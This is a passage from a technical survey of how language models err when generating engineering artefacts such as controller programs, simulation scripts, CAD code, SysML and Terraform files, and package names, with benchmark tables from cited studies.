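A validator would accept even the second, wrapped form, because the schema above marks no field as required and JSON Schema allows extra fields by default. The receiving program would still not find "start" where it looks for it.

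In the affected models, the share of outputs in the wrong form rose from 2–3% with flat schemas to 68–69% with reusable definitions, even though the prompt told the models not to return the schema. To test the cause, the researchers replaced each reference with the full definition. On the affected forms, the share of fields extracted correctly then rose from 27.4% to 91.8% for Qwen3-VL 2B and from 22.3% to 73.9% for InternVL3.5 1B, so the models could evidently read most of the forms. Pydantic produces reusable definitions by default, so engineers may run into this problem without having written any.

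Models can also echo a schema that has no reusable definitions. In Verma's study, the third step used such a schema, and GPT-4o returned it in 29 of 70 first attempts and GPT-4o mini in 8 of 70. The schemas for the first two steps do have reusable definitions, but neither model echoed them on a first attempt. None of the GPT-5.6 models returned a schema at any step.

Presenting the schema in another form may help smaller models. Barzelay and colleagues gave the two h2oVL models in their tests a template with empty values instead of a schema. Neither model echoed the template, but they left 27% and 52% of the fields empty. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), which describes a system that writes test scenarios as JSON, reports better results from smaller models when the prompt gave the schema as a TypeScript interface. The researchers suggest this is because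 models have seen more program code than JSON schemas in training, but they give no figures for the improvement.

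## Programs and design models that engineering tools reject

Many engineering artefacts are programs or design models written in a specialised language, such as the code for a factory controller or the commands that build a machine part. The compilers, simulators and geometry programs that read them apply many more rules than a data schema does. The strongest language models now satisfy most of these rules on short tasks, but the tools often accept output that does the wrong thing.

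### Controller programs in Structured Text

A programmable logic controller is an industrial computer that controls machinery in repeated scans. In each scan, it reads its inputs, runs its program once and updates its outputs. Values stored in one scan carry over to the next, so outputs can depend on earlier inputs as well as current ones. Engineers often write these programs in Structured Text, a language with Pascal-like syntax.

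In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 Structured Text tasks. Each prompt described the required behaviour and listed the inputs and outputs. The researchers compiled each model's program and ran it alongside a hidden reference program, with the same inputs and a simulated clock. They compared every output after every scan, and a model failed the task if any output differed. The median reference program had 29 lines, and the median test lasted 15 scans. The results are for one attempt per task, with models accessed in September 2026.

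| Model | Compiles | Matches the reference | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 84.4% | 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 82.7% | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.0% | 79.7% | 9.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.1% | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 72.8% | 11.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.4% | 71.1% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.1% | 69.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.1% | 58.5% | 10.6 |

Compile rates miss a larger share of a model's mistakes when the model is better at syntax. About three quarters of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures were compilation errors, but only about a fifth of GPT-5.5's were. The other failed outputs compiled but behaved differently from the reference.

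The gap between how often programs compile and how often they behave correctly widens as programs get longer. The next table combines the results for all eight models and groups the tasks by the length of the reference program.

| Lines in the reference | Tasks | Compiles | Matches the reference | Gap in points | Share of compiled programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 75 | 90.83% | 87.17% | 3.67 | 4% |
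| 21–40 | 145 | 88.62% | 80.43% | 8.19 | 9% |
| 41–80 | 54 | 72.92% | 54.63% | 18.29 | 25% |
| More than 80 | 27 | 72.69% | 48.61% | 24.07 | 33% |

The compile rate is almost the same in the two groups with the longest programs, so an engineer who checked only whether programs compile would not notice that the longest ones behave incorrectly more often. But the last group has only 27 tasks, so its figures are the least certain.

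One of GPT-4o's programs compiled despite a fault. The task was to write a shift register, a row of four bits that all move one place along when a new bit enters at the front. A correct program copies the third bit into the fourth place first, then the second into the third, and so on. GPT-4o's program started at the front, so the new bit overwrote the first place and spread through the row within one scan. When a 0 entered a row of four 1s, the result was 0000 instead of 0111. Two scans later a reset hid the error, and the program finished with the correct outputs.

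Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs, generated by five of the models, that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. In 144 of them the error was temporary, and the outputs matched the reference again later in the same test. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of the failures, and checking every fifth scan plus the first and last would have missed 34.

The same five models produced 146 compile failures. In 78 of them, the first error the compiler reported was a malformed statement or declaration. In another 21, it was an invalid variable reference, which is similar to an undeclared resource in Terraform (a language for describing cloud infrastructure) or an unknown signal in vehicle software.

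Fixing compile errors does not necessarily fix behaviour. With a workflow that planned the program first and returned compiler errors to the model, the average compile rate across the eight models rose from 84.9% to 90.5%, but the share of programs that matched the reference stayed at about 74%.

### Simulation scripts for LAMMPS

LAMMPS is a widely used program for molecular dynamics, which calculates the movement of atoms in very small time steps. Researchers control it with scripts in its own command language. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) collected 240 scripts from eight models, each of which attempted three tasks ten times. The tasks were to simulate an aluminium crystal held at room temperature and pressure, a nickel crystal heated from 300 to 2,500 kelvin, and a niobium projectile hitting a niobium target at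 2 kilometres per second.

A program first replaced the variables in each script with their values and wrote out loops in full. A parser then checked the commands, and LAMMPS ran the script for ten time steps. Finally, the researchers checked the script against a list of physical criteria, such as temperatures, dimensions and heating rates.

| Scripts that passed each stage | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 (150 scripts) | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (90 scripts) |
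|---|---|---|
| Variables and loops resolved | 146 (97%) | 87 (97%) |
| Parser | 111 (74%) | 82 (91%) |
| Ten time steps without changes | 48 (32%) | 50 (56%) |
| Every physical criterion | 41 (27.3%) | 41 (46%) |

Experts did the last check by hand for the older models, but the newer ones had only an automated check, so the 46% is less certain than the 27.3%.

Among the older models, the most common failure was a script that parsed but did not run, and a single setting caused more than half of these failures. A LAMMPS script must specify which formula describes the forces between atoms. Several closely related options exist for metals, and models often wrote "eam" where the script needed "eam/alloy". When Holbrook and colleagues replaced the setting with a dummy that applies no forces, another 34 scripts ran, and 18 of those met all the other criteria. None of Claude Opus 4's ten nickel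 scripts ran as written, but all ten ran with the dummy and eight were otherwise correct. The prompts did not specify the option because experts treat the choice as common knowledge, so some of these failures are due as much to gaps in the request as to errors by the model.

GPT-5.4's scripts passed the parser 24 times out of 30 but ran only 8 times, largely because the model put one command before the definition of the simulation box. The parser missed this error because it checks individual commands but not their order.

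Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Across all eight models, 58 of 80 aluminium scripts were correct as written, compared with 23 of 80 for nickel and one of 80, by GPT-5, for the niobium impact. The impact task mixes nanometres with multiples of the crystal spacing, while the script needs ångströms (tenths of a nanometre). The impact speed has to be 20 ångströms per picosecond, but models frequently wrote 2000, a hundred times too fast. Some also used a command option that LAMMPS does not have, "velocity add", which the researchers found in a single informal forum discussion.

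A script that passes every automated stage can still simulate the wrong thing. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could run the automated checks while it wrote. Its impact script passed them all, but the simulated system was 3.3 times too large in each direction, and only a human reviewer caught the error.

### Shapes that a CAD program cannot build

In parametric computer-aided design (CAD), a part is a sequence of editable steps, such as drawing a flat outline, stretching it into a solid, cutting a hole and rounding an edge. A geometry engine called the kernel carries out the steps. The result is invalid if the code for these steps doesn't run or the kernel cannot build a proper solid from it. For example, an outline with a gap does not enclose an area that the kernel can stretch into a solid. Errors also spread, because later steps refer to the results of earlier ones. If a cut in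 the wrong place removes an edge, the later instruction to round that edge fails.

*ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems on 1,000 text descriptions, selected with a preference for industrial and complex parts. The overlap in the table is the volume that the generated and intended shapes share, divided by the volume they cover together, averaged over valid shapes only.

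| System | Valid shapes | Overlap with the intended shape |
|---|---|---|
| CADFusion | 76.9% | 19% |
| Text-to-CadQuery | 78.2% | 14% |
| CAD-Coder | 91.6% | 23% |
| HistCAD | 97.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 98.5% | 86% |
| ReliCAD | 99.8% | 88% |

The first four are models trained specifically for CAD. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and ReliCAD is the researchers' own system, which also uses GPT-5.5 but plans the part first and runs up to three rounds of corrections. HistCAD and GPT-5.5 differ by less than one percentage point in validity, yet GPT-5.5's shapes were far closer to the intended ones, so validity now barely distinguishes the best systems on this test.

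The rate of invalid outputs also depends on how the parts are described. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two sets of prompts for CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. About 54.5% of the model's outputs were invalid with descriptions from an existing dataset, which often contain redundant detail, compared with about 13% with a new set of shorter descriptions written for CadQuery. The parts may also have differed in difficulty, so the wording may not account for the whole improvement.

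Detailed features are still harder for models to generate. *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation* (2026) reports that only 0.91% of its specialised system's standard shapes were invalid, but that competing systems often failed on parts with rounded or bevelled edges. *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) also found that performance dropped substantially on advanced features. Specialised training can improve accuracy. In *CAD-WAM*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that their specialised model produced more accurate shapes than general models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which used the same modelling commands.

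A stricter definition of validity lowers the scores of even the newest systems. Engineers usually want a part they can edit, not just a fixed shape that looks right. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) therefore gave credit for geometry only if the file contained a single solid built with the CAD program's own editable features. They also checked named dimensions, such as the 86 parameters of one perforated plate. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5 in the coding agent Claude Code, averaged 61.03% over 100 tasks, with partial credit included. It averaged 84.66% on the 40 tasks that started from an engineering drawing, which puts its average on the 60 text-based tasks below 50%.

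### SysML v2 and its predecessor

SysML is a language for describing the parts of a system, their connections and the requirements they must meet. Version 2 added a textual notation that a compiler can check, and it renamed basic concepts. For example, it uses "part def" for a type of component, which version 1 called a "block".

*Automated Semantic Fault Localization in INCOSE SysML v2* (Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Cibrián and colleagues in which general models often produced plausible SysML v2 text that failed the syntax check. Common errors included syntax from SysML v1 and keywords that do not exist in v2.

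The likely reason is that language models were trained on little correct version 2 text. Al-Shami and colleagues used 256 files from the language's official repository as valid examples. The older version has the same name and purpose, so its vocabulary is a natural substitute when a model has not learned the new vocabulary.

Cibrián and colleagues also built an agent that looks up examples and corrects errors that a parser finds. It scored 2.5 on their benchmark, while the plain language models scored 1.0. Those scores are not pass rates, so they don't show how many design models the parser rejected. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) concludes from earlier systems that structured prompts and repeated correction can make output much more likely to pass a parser. The rules can also go in the prompt, and *A System Model Generation Benchmark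 from Natural Language Requirements* (2025) includes a prompt that contains part of the version 2 grammar.

The compiler does not catch connections that make no physical sense. Al-Shami and colleagues deliberately created 1,402 faulty models, for instance by connecting a port that transmits torque to an electrical one, and kept only those that compiled. A controller program can be run alongside a reference to check its behaviour, but most SysML v2 models do not run, so finding such faults requires separate rules about which connections are physically valid.

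### Scarce examples, new versions or long programs

Researchers often blame rejected output on scarce training data. That explanation fits SysML v2, and also TLA+, where most attempts in the study described earlier had invalid syntax. But scarcity matters less when a strong model gets the missing information in its prompt. In Cunha and Macedo's Alloy experiment, five worked examples removed nearly all the syntax errors. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5, given four examples and a set of well-described commands, produced more valid shapes than four systems trained on CAD data.

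When a language changes version, the model has seen few examples of the new syntax and has also learned the old syntax, which is similar but now wrong. The resulting errors are recognisable because the rejected keywords are valid in the older version. An engineer who finds many such keywords can put the new grammar in the prompt. Scarce training examples explain why tools reject generated text, but not why a program compiles and then misbehaves.

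Length can explain both kinds of failure, because small chances of error add up over the lines of a program as they do over the items of a long list. With a 1% chance of a fatal mistake per line, 90% of 10-line programs would be correct, 55% of 60-line programs and 37% of 100-line programs. The Structured Text results fall similarly, from 87% in the shortest group to 55% for 41 to 80 lines and 49% above 80 lines. Longer programs may therefore fail more often even if no single line is harder to write. However, Chen and colleagues grouped existing tasks by length rather than lengthening the same task, so the longer programs may also have had more difficult logic.

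The CAD results support the idea that errors build up from step to step. The model by Li and colleagues receives the actual shape after each step before choosing the next step, and its advantage over other specialised systems was larger on parts that needed more steps. The niobium task in LAMMPS, by contrast, was hard mainly because many values had to agree with one another. A single wrong unit could spoil an otherwise correct script of any length.

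### State machines with missing or added parts

A diagram can pass its tool's checks and still leave out part of the requested system. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on drawing state machines in PlantUML from written requirements. The 80 state machines come from open-source embedded software, and their reference diagrams average about eight states and 14 transitions.

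| Model | Diagram compiles | States covered | Transitions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 71.8% | 65.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.9% | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.7% | 76.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.5% | 74.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.2% | 75.1% | 56.0% |
| StarCoder | 35.5% | 31.3% | 15.3% |

The five large models left out about a quarter of the states, or roughly two per diagram. Compilation failures cannot explain this, because even if every diagram that failed to compile scored zero, the others would still lack at least a fifth of their states. DeepSeek-V3.2's narrow lead in states deserves little weight, because the researchers used the same model to draft the reference diagrams and requirements before correcting them by hand.

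Coverage does not penalise surplus states. To find other kinds of error, Huang and colleagues examined 50 incorrect outputs from their state machine tasks, which included writing code as well as diagrams. In seven (14%), the model had added unnecessary hierarchy, for instance by placing states inside new parent states. In 11 (22%), it had merged or dropped conditions on transitions.

Extra hierarchy can change behaviour. In the door controller from the first section, a model might group "Opening" and "Closing" under a new parent state, "Moving". If it then attached the obstacle transition to "Moving", the transition would apply to both states, so an obstacle would block the door while it was opening as well as closing. Every name would still resolve and the diagram would compile.

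Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite tendency in *LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment* (Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues, 2026). Two people compared its state machines for university course problems with expert solutions and gave half marks for partly correct elements. With a single prompt, precision (credit earned divided by the number of elements counted as drawn) was 0.911, and recall (the same credit divided by the number of elements in the expert solution) was 0.674. The raters found no surplus elements, so only the half marks brought precision below 1. Dividing recall by precision therefore shows that about 74% of the expected elements earned some credit, while the rest were missing or wrong.

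| Element | Missing or wrong, single prompt | Missing or wrong, after a second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| States | 14% | 7% |
| Transitions | 25% | 6% |
| Conditions on transitions | 39% | 14% |
| Actions | 43% | 27% |
| All elements | 26% | 12% |

The second prompt told the model to review its draft for six common errors, such as missing transitions. The single-prompt results cover seven problems and the other results cover nine, so the different sets of problems may explain part of the difference. Conditions and actions were probably hardest because descriptions often only imply them.

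An earlier study from the same university, *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues, 2026), did find surplus hierarchy. It tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight problems, most of which Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues also used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's precision for parent states was only 0.56, so nearly half of those it drew had no counterpart in the expert solution. The newer model may well be better, but the scoring also changed. Abdulkarim and colleagues counted every element without a counterpart as an error, whereas Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues counted one only if it also contradicted the description. A harmless extra parent state would therefore lower the score only in the earlier study.

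## References to undeclared states, signals and resources

A program can check an artefact's references without running the artefact. It collects the names the artefact uses in one set, *U*, and the names it may use in another, *D*. Any name in *U* but not in *D* is a hallucinated reference, and the artefact passes this reference check if there are none. In the version of the door controller with a transition to "Ajar", the only hallucinated reference is "Ajar".

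The permitted names are defined in different places. An artefact usually declares its own states and variables. An altered chart must use only the IDs in the chart that the engineer supplied, but some of the Stateflow mutants used others. Vendors define other names in their catalogues, such as the settings that a cloud service accepts.

### Three kinds of bad reference

Suppose the company that makes the door also makes a gate whose controller has a "Locked" state. The transition out of "Blocked" should go to "Opening", but a language model gets it wrong in one of three ways.

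| Name the model wrote | Where the name exists | In this controller's list? | In a list of all the company's states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ajar" | Nowhere | No | No |
| "Locked" | In the gate controller | No | Yes |
| "Open" | In this controller | Yes | Yes |

The reference check cannot catch a transition from "Blocked" to "Open" that should lead to "Opening", because it tests only whether a name is declared, and "Open" is declared. With this mistake, the controller would treat a half-closed door as fully open. Catching it requires a rule about allowed transitions, such as "'Blocked' may lead only to 'Opening'", or a test that runs the controller.

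Checking names against a list can miss undeclared references if the list is too broad. *Software Defined Vehicle Code Generation* (2025) describes the Vehicle Signal Specification (VSS), an industry catalogue of standard names for a vehicle's sensors, actuators and other data. In *LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems* (2025), an optional validator checks that each signal chosen by a language model appears in the full VSS catalogue. This stops invented signals, but it would accept a standard signal that a particular car does not have.

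Hardware engineers face the same problem when a specification and a circuit use different names. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) reports a test with 20 generated assertions, which are statements that must hold while a circuit runs. Four used a signal that appeared in the specification but not in the circuit's code, so a check against the specification would have passed them.

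### Resources and settings in Terraform

Terraform files contain both locally declared names and names from a catalogue. An engineer describes each piece of cloud infrastructure, called a resource, in a block like these:

```hcl
resource "aws_kms_key" "logs" {
  description = "Key for log files"
}

resource "aws_cloudwatch_log_group" "network" {
  name       = "network-logs"
  kms_key_id = aws_kms_key.log_key.arn
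}
```

Resource types such as "aws_kms_key" and arguments such as "kms_key_id" must match the schema of the provider, the plug-in for a particular cloud. The engineer chooses the labels "logs" and "network". This file contains one bad reference, because the last argument points to a key labelled "log_key" but the only key the file declares is labelled "logs".

In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write Terraform files for 458 tasks. Technical validation failed for 288 of the files, with 774 errors in total. The researchers attributed 503 of the errors (65.0%) to factual incorrectness, meaning that the file contradicted the provider's rules, and nearly all of these were incorrect names.

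| Error | Number | Share of all 774 |
|---|---|---|
| Argument that is not allowed there | 326 | 42.1% |
| Unsupported type of nested block | 104 | 13.4% |
| Resource type that does not exist | 44 | 5.7% |
| Reference to an invalid or missing resource | 10 | 1.3% |
| Attribute that does not exist | 3 | 0.4% |
| All bad names | 487 | 62.9% |

Most of the other errors were omissions, such as a missing required argument, and only 12 were basic syntax or formatting errors. GPT-4o could write the language well enough but lacked, or failed to use, information about what the provider accepts.

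Nekrasov and colleagues then searched the provider's change log to see whether the unsupported names were out of date. They found deprecation records for 17 of the 326 arguments, 2 of the 104 blocks and none of the 44 resource types, and classed the rest as hallucinated. That label is too broad for the arguments and blocks, because the search covered only entries about the resource in question, so an argument that belongs to a different resource would also count as hallucinated. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied CloudFormation, Amazon's own language for the same purpose. They counted invented properties together with properties borrowed from other services, and found that the two made up 6.44% of errors. Neither study shows how many of the names were entirely invented.

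Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested three models on 186 Terraform tasks, with one attempt per task and no documentation. GPT-4o failed validation on 76 tasks, GPT-5.4 on 28, and the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 144. When the models had documentation and up to three corrections, invented properties still caused 27 of Qwen's 69 remaining failures, compared with 2 of GPT-4o's 29. Jouini notes that Terraform's error message identifies the wrong name but doesn't give the right one, so it is little help to a model that has never learned it.

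Undeclared resources were a small part of GPT-4o's errors, but they were the main cause of failure for two models in a later comparison. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) tested seven models in May 2026 on 17 tasks, with six prompts per task and five runs per prompt. GPT-5.4 passed validation in 435 of 510 runs (85.3%) and Claude Opus 4 in 410 (80.4%). When these two models failed, it was mostly because they referred to undeclared resources in complex setups that combined private networks with encryption keys. Vargas and colleagues give no count for this error. If "mostly" means more than half of the failures, it affected 7–15% of GPT-5.4's outputs and 10–20% of Claude Opus 4's.

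These references usually made sense. For example, a model would write a configuration that needed an encryption key but leave out the block that creates it. Vargas and colleagues suggest that stronger models attempt more elaborate designs and so have more parts to connect. They did not test this, but it would explain why the error is common in models that know the provider's schema well. An engineer can fix the error by adding the missing resource to the file, but cannot fix an invented argument by adding it to Amazon's schema.

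GPT-5.4 also produced pairs of resources that refer to each other, such as a key and a log group. A reference check passes them because the file declares both, but Terraform rejects the file because it cannot create either resource first.

Some Terraform files use a resource type that exists but is wrong for the request. One prompt asked for a serverless cluster on MSK, an Amazon service for data streams. GPT-4o used the type "aws_msk_cluster" instead of "aws_msk_serverless_cluster". Both types exist, so the file passed validation, and only a separate comparison with the request exposed the mistake. Nekrasov and colleagues classified 42 errors in files that were valid but did not meet the request, and 14 of them were unsuitable resource types like this one.

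### Vehicle signals

In an automotive experiment, one kind of bad reference replaced another. In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) asked for a Python program that turns off a car's windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. The program needs two VSS signals, one that reports whether the bonnet is open and one that sets the wiper mode.

The researchers tried three prompts. One contained only the task, another added a list of about 20 signals for the bonnet and wipers, and the most detailed also included a code skeleton with gaps to fill. When a program failed, they sent the model the error and asked for a correction. They describe five rounds of repair, although their results list a first attempt and four corrections. Each program started with a score of 1.0 and lost 0.2 for an error that stopped it from compiling or running and 0.1 for a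 wrong or misused signal. The table gives the first and last scores.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| Task and signal list | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.7 |
| Task, signal list and skeleton | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 0.9 |

All three models invented vehicle signals when the prompt contained only the task. When the prompt also listed the signals, none of the models invented any, but all three wrongly chose `Wiping.System.Mode` instead of `Wiping.Mode`, which has the same long prefix. Repair did not produce a working program with either prompt.

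Most of the errors that Pavel and colleagues describe for these two prompts involve classes and attributes of the software library, which the signal list did not cover. With the skeleton, which supplied the correct imports, two of the three models succeeded. When a program uses names from two sources, an engineer who supplies the names from only one should expect errors in the other.

With the skeleton, GPT-4o tried to set a value on a signal that isn't an actuator, and the library automatically rejected this. GPT-4o then used `Wiping.System.Mode`, which was also wrong, and corrected it on the next attempt. Codex also used `Wiping.System.Mode`, and the wipers kept running with the bonnet open. It eventually reported that the task was impossible with the signals provided. Checking a signal's type can therefore catch some wrong choices among declared names, but others appear only when the program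 runs.

This was a single task, and all three models are now old. More recent results are better, at least when software narrows the catalogue first. Petrovic and Knoll (2026), in *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs*, report that GPT-5 matched events to VSS signals with 100% accuracy when it had 20 candidates and about 90% when it had 50. For signals on CAN-FD, a network whose signal definitions are specific to the vehicle, accuracy was 90% with 20 candidates and 80% with 50.

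### Method calls in Java mutants

Java mutants fail in a similar way, because a small change to a line can introduce a method or variable that the program lacks. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* reports that, for GPT and DeepSeek models, about 40% of the mutants that did not compile had altered a method call or a member reference (a use of a variable or field) in the original code.

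That 40% shows where the failed mutants changed the code, not why they failed. Java code is full of method calls, so a large share of failures at method calls does not by itself show that they are riskier to change. The study's sample of 384 failed mutants from GPT models gives better evidence. Unknown methods caused 27.3% of the errors, unknown variables 11.2% and unknown types 9.6%, so bad references together account for 48.1%. Broken code structure, such as unmatched brackets, caused 22.9%.

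Mutants did not compile more often when the prompt contained the whole source file instead of just the method to be changed. On a subset of 306 bugs, the share that compiled fell from 80.1% to 78.4% for GPT-4o and from 82.8% to 79.5% for DeepSeek-V3. This suggests that the models did not invent names solely because the real ones were missing from the prompt. The comparison is only a rough test, because the rates cover every kind of compile error and some of the methods that a mutant could call are in other files.

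### Why a model can miss a name in its prompt

A model can write an undeclared name even when it has only a few declared names to choose from. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) gives an extreme example from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that was completing a matrix multiplication routine. The existing code declared `A_shared`, `B_shared` and `C_local`. The model used `B_shared` and `C_local` correctly but wrote `ictensor_q_newQ` instead of `A_shared`.

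One possible reason is that similar names compete for attention. In a simplified attention calculation, every name in the prompt gets a score, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If the right name scores 5 points higher than each of the others, its weight among *N* names is

*e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + *N* − 1)

In this calculation, the right name gets 89% of the total weight among 20 names, 75% among 50 and 13% among 982. Among 982 names, it still has the highest weight, but most of the total goes to wrong names. Real models combine many such calculations and can learn to separate names more sharply, so these percentages do not predict error rates.

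Results with vehicle signals fit this account. In *Req2Road*, Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to pick the signals for a system that detects children left in parked cars. The model found all four correct signals in a list of 16, but only two in the full catalogue of 982. GPT-5 was also less accurate with 50 candidates than with 20. But a longer list also makes the prompt longer, and four signals are a very small sample.

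Other experiments separate the two effects. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that accuracy fell steadily as similar but wrong entries accumulated, regardless of prompt length. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) examined about 15,000 errors in a related test, in which models had to recall one of several values for the same item. The model gave a value that was not in the prompt in fewer than 1% of these errors. In roughly half it gave no value, and many of the rest were real values from the wrong position. Similarly, the models in the wiper experiment stopped inventing signals once they had a list but still chose the wrong entry.

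However, similar names do not always confuse a strong model. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested models on prompts of 300 records in which the wrong entries shared a surname with the right one. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly, GPT-4.1 answered 98.3% correctly, and the smaller Gemma 3 12B answered about 89% correctly. The experiment did not measure attention directly.

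Names learned in training may also override those in the prompt. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) sets out a way to study such conflicts in code generation, which starts by recording a model's answer without the contradicting information. Earlier research identified attention heads that seemed to promote answers from either memory or the prompt. But according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that these heads can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting one of them is not a reliable way to make a model follow the prompt.

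Good evidence shows that similar entries interfere with one another, but evidence about the mechanism inside the model is much weaker. Most of these experiments involve looking up a stated fact. Choosing a wiper signal is harder because the model must work out which of two plausible names refers to the signal with the required function.

### Fifty references in one artefact

Small chances of error add up over references as they do over lines of code. If an artefact contains 50 references, each is right with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

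0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

About four in ten artefacts would contain at least one bad reference. For 95% of artefacts to have none, each reference would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful because a model that uses the wrong name for a sensor once will probably use it every time the sensor appears. The next table keeps the accuracy per reference at 99% and changes only how the errors are grouped.

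| How the errors occur | Chance that all 50 references are right |
|---|---|
| Each reference fails separately | 60.5% |
| There are 10 names, each used five times, and all uses of a name are right or wrong together | 90.4% |
| All 50 references are right or wrong together | 99% |

Terraform errors bunch together in some files. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 774 errors across 458 files, or 1.69 per file. If the errors had fallen at random, about 18% of the files (*e*^−1.69) would have had none. In fact 37.1% had none, and one file had 17, which random scatter would almost never produce. (The researchers also report an average of 2.46 errors per failed file, which implies a slightly lower total and would raise the expected 18% to 21%.) A single error rate for every file is therefore a poor model. The bunching does not prove that one bad name leads to another, because the count includes every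 kind of technical error and longer files have more chances to go wrong.

The risk also varies with the task, which the average doesn't show. In the CloudFormation study, about 25% of first attempts could be deployed overall, but only 12.8% at the highest difficulty level, where templates have at least 200 lines, 12 resources or 14 parameters. A success rate measured on small templates is therefore not a reliable guide for large ones.

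Retries show the same unevenness. GPT-4o, with access to documentation, solved 70.4% of Jouini's tasks at the first attempt. After four attempts, 29 tasks (15.6%) were still unsolved, even though the model saw the error messages. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, fewer than 1% would have remained. Eleven of the 29 failed because the hidden test required a particular label, such as "example" for a storage bucket, that was not in the prompt, so retrying could not be expected to help. When Jouini added the text of the test to the prompt, GPT-4o solved all 11.

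## References to software packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, bundles of code that other people have published for reuse. A public registry stores each package under a unique name, and an installation command downloads whatever is stored under the name it is given. Python's main registry is PyPI, JavaScript's is npm and Rust's is crates.io. Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a Python program that reads sensor limits from the tables in a manufacturer's PDF data sheet. The model has to pick a package that can read such tables and write its exact name.

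The prompt normally doesn't contain the name of the package, so the model has to recall it from its training. An engineer can list a controller's five states in a prompt, but there are too many packages to list. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, counted about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm.

### What counts as an invented package

A package hallucination is a generated reference to a package that is not in the programming language's registry. The package hallucination rate is usually the percentage of package names in the output that are hallucinated. If 100 programs mention 250 packages and 10 of those do not exist, the rate is 4%. Some studies instead report the percentage of programs with at least one hallucinated name, which would be 8% if the 10 names were spread over 8 programs.

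Correct code can look like it contains a package hallucination, because the name a program imports often differs from the name of the package. For example, Python engineers install the image library OpenCV as "opencv-python" but write `import cv2` to use it. Standard-library modules, which come with the language, may not appear in the package registry. A study that looks up every imported name there will count some working programs as wrong unless it accounts for both cases.

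*Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as hallucinated if it exists today but first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could not have learned the name, so the match is a coincidence.

*Importing Phantoms* also distinguishes natural from induced hallucination. In a natural hallucination, the user describes a task and the model invents a package name on its own. In an induced one, the user asks for a package that does not exist and the model writes code that uses it. Natural hallucinations depend mainly on what the model remembers, while induced ones also depend on whether it will contradict the user.

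### Rates when the model chooses the package

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, published at USENIX Security 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. Some prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. Overall, 19.7% of the packages the models named did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, so most of the package names must have come from open-source models.

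Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The first version of the paper, from May, reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. In November, Churilov rechecked every name against the live registries and replaced those figures with 3.63% to 5.02%. The largest correction was to stop counting import names that belong to real packages.

| Model | Package names that were invented | Answers with an invented name | Answers without usable code |
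|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
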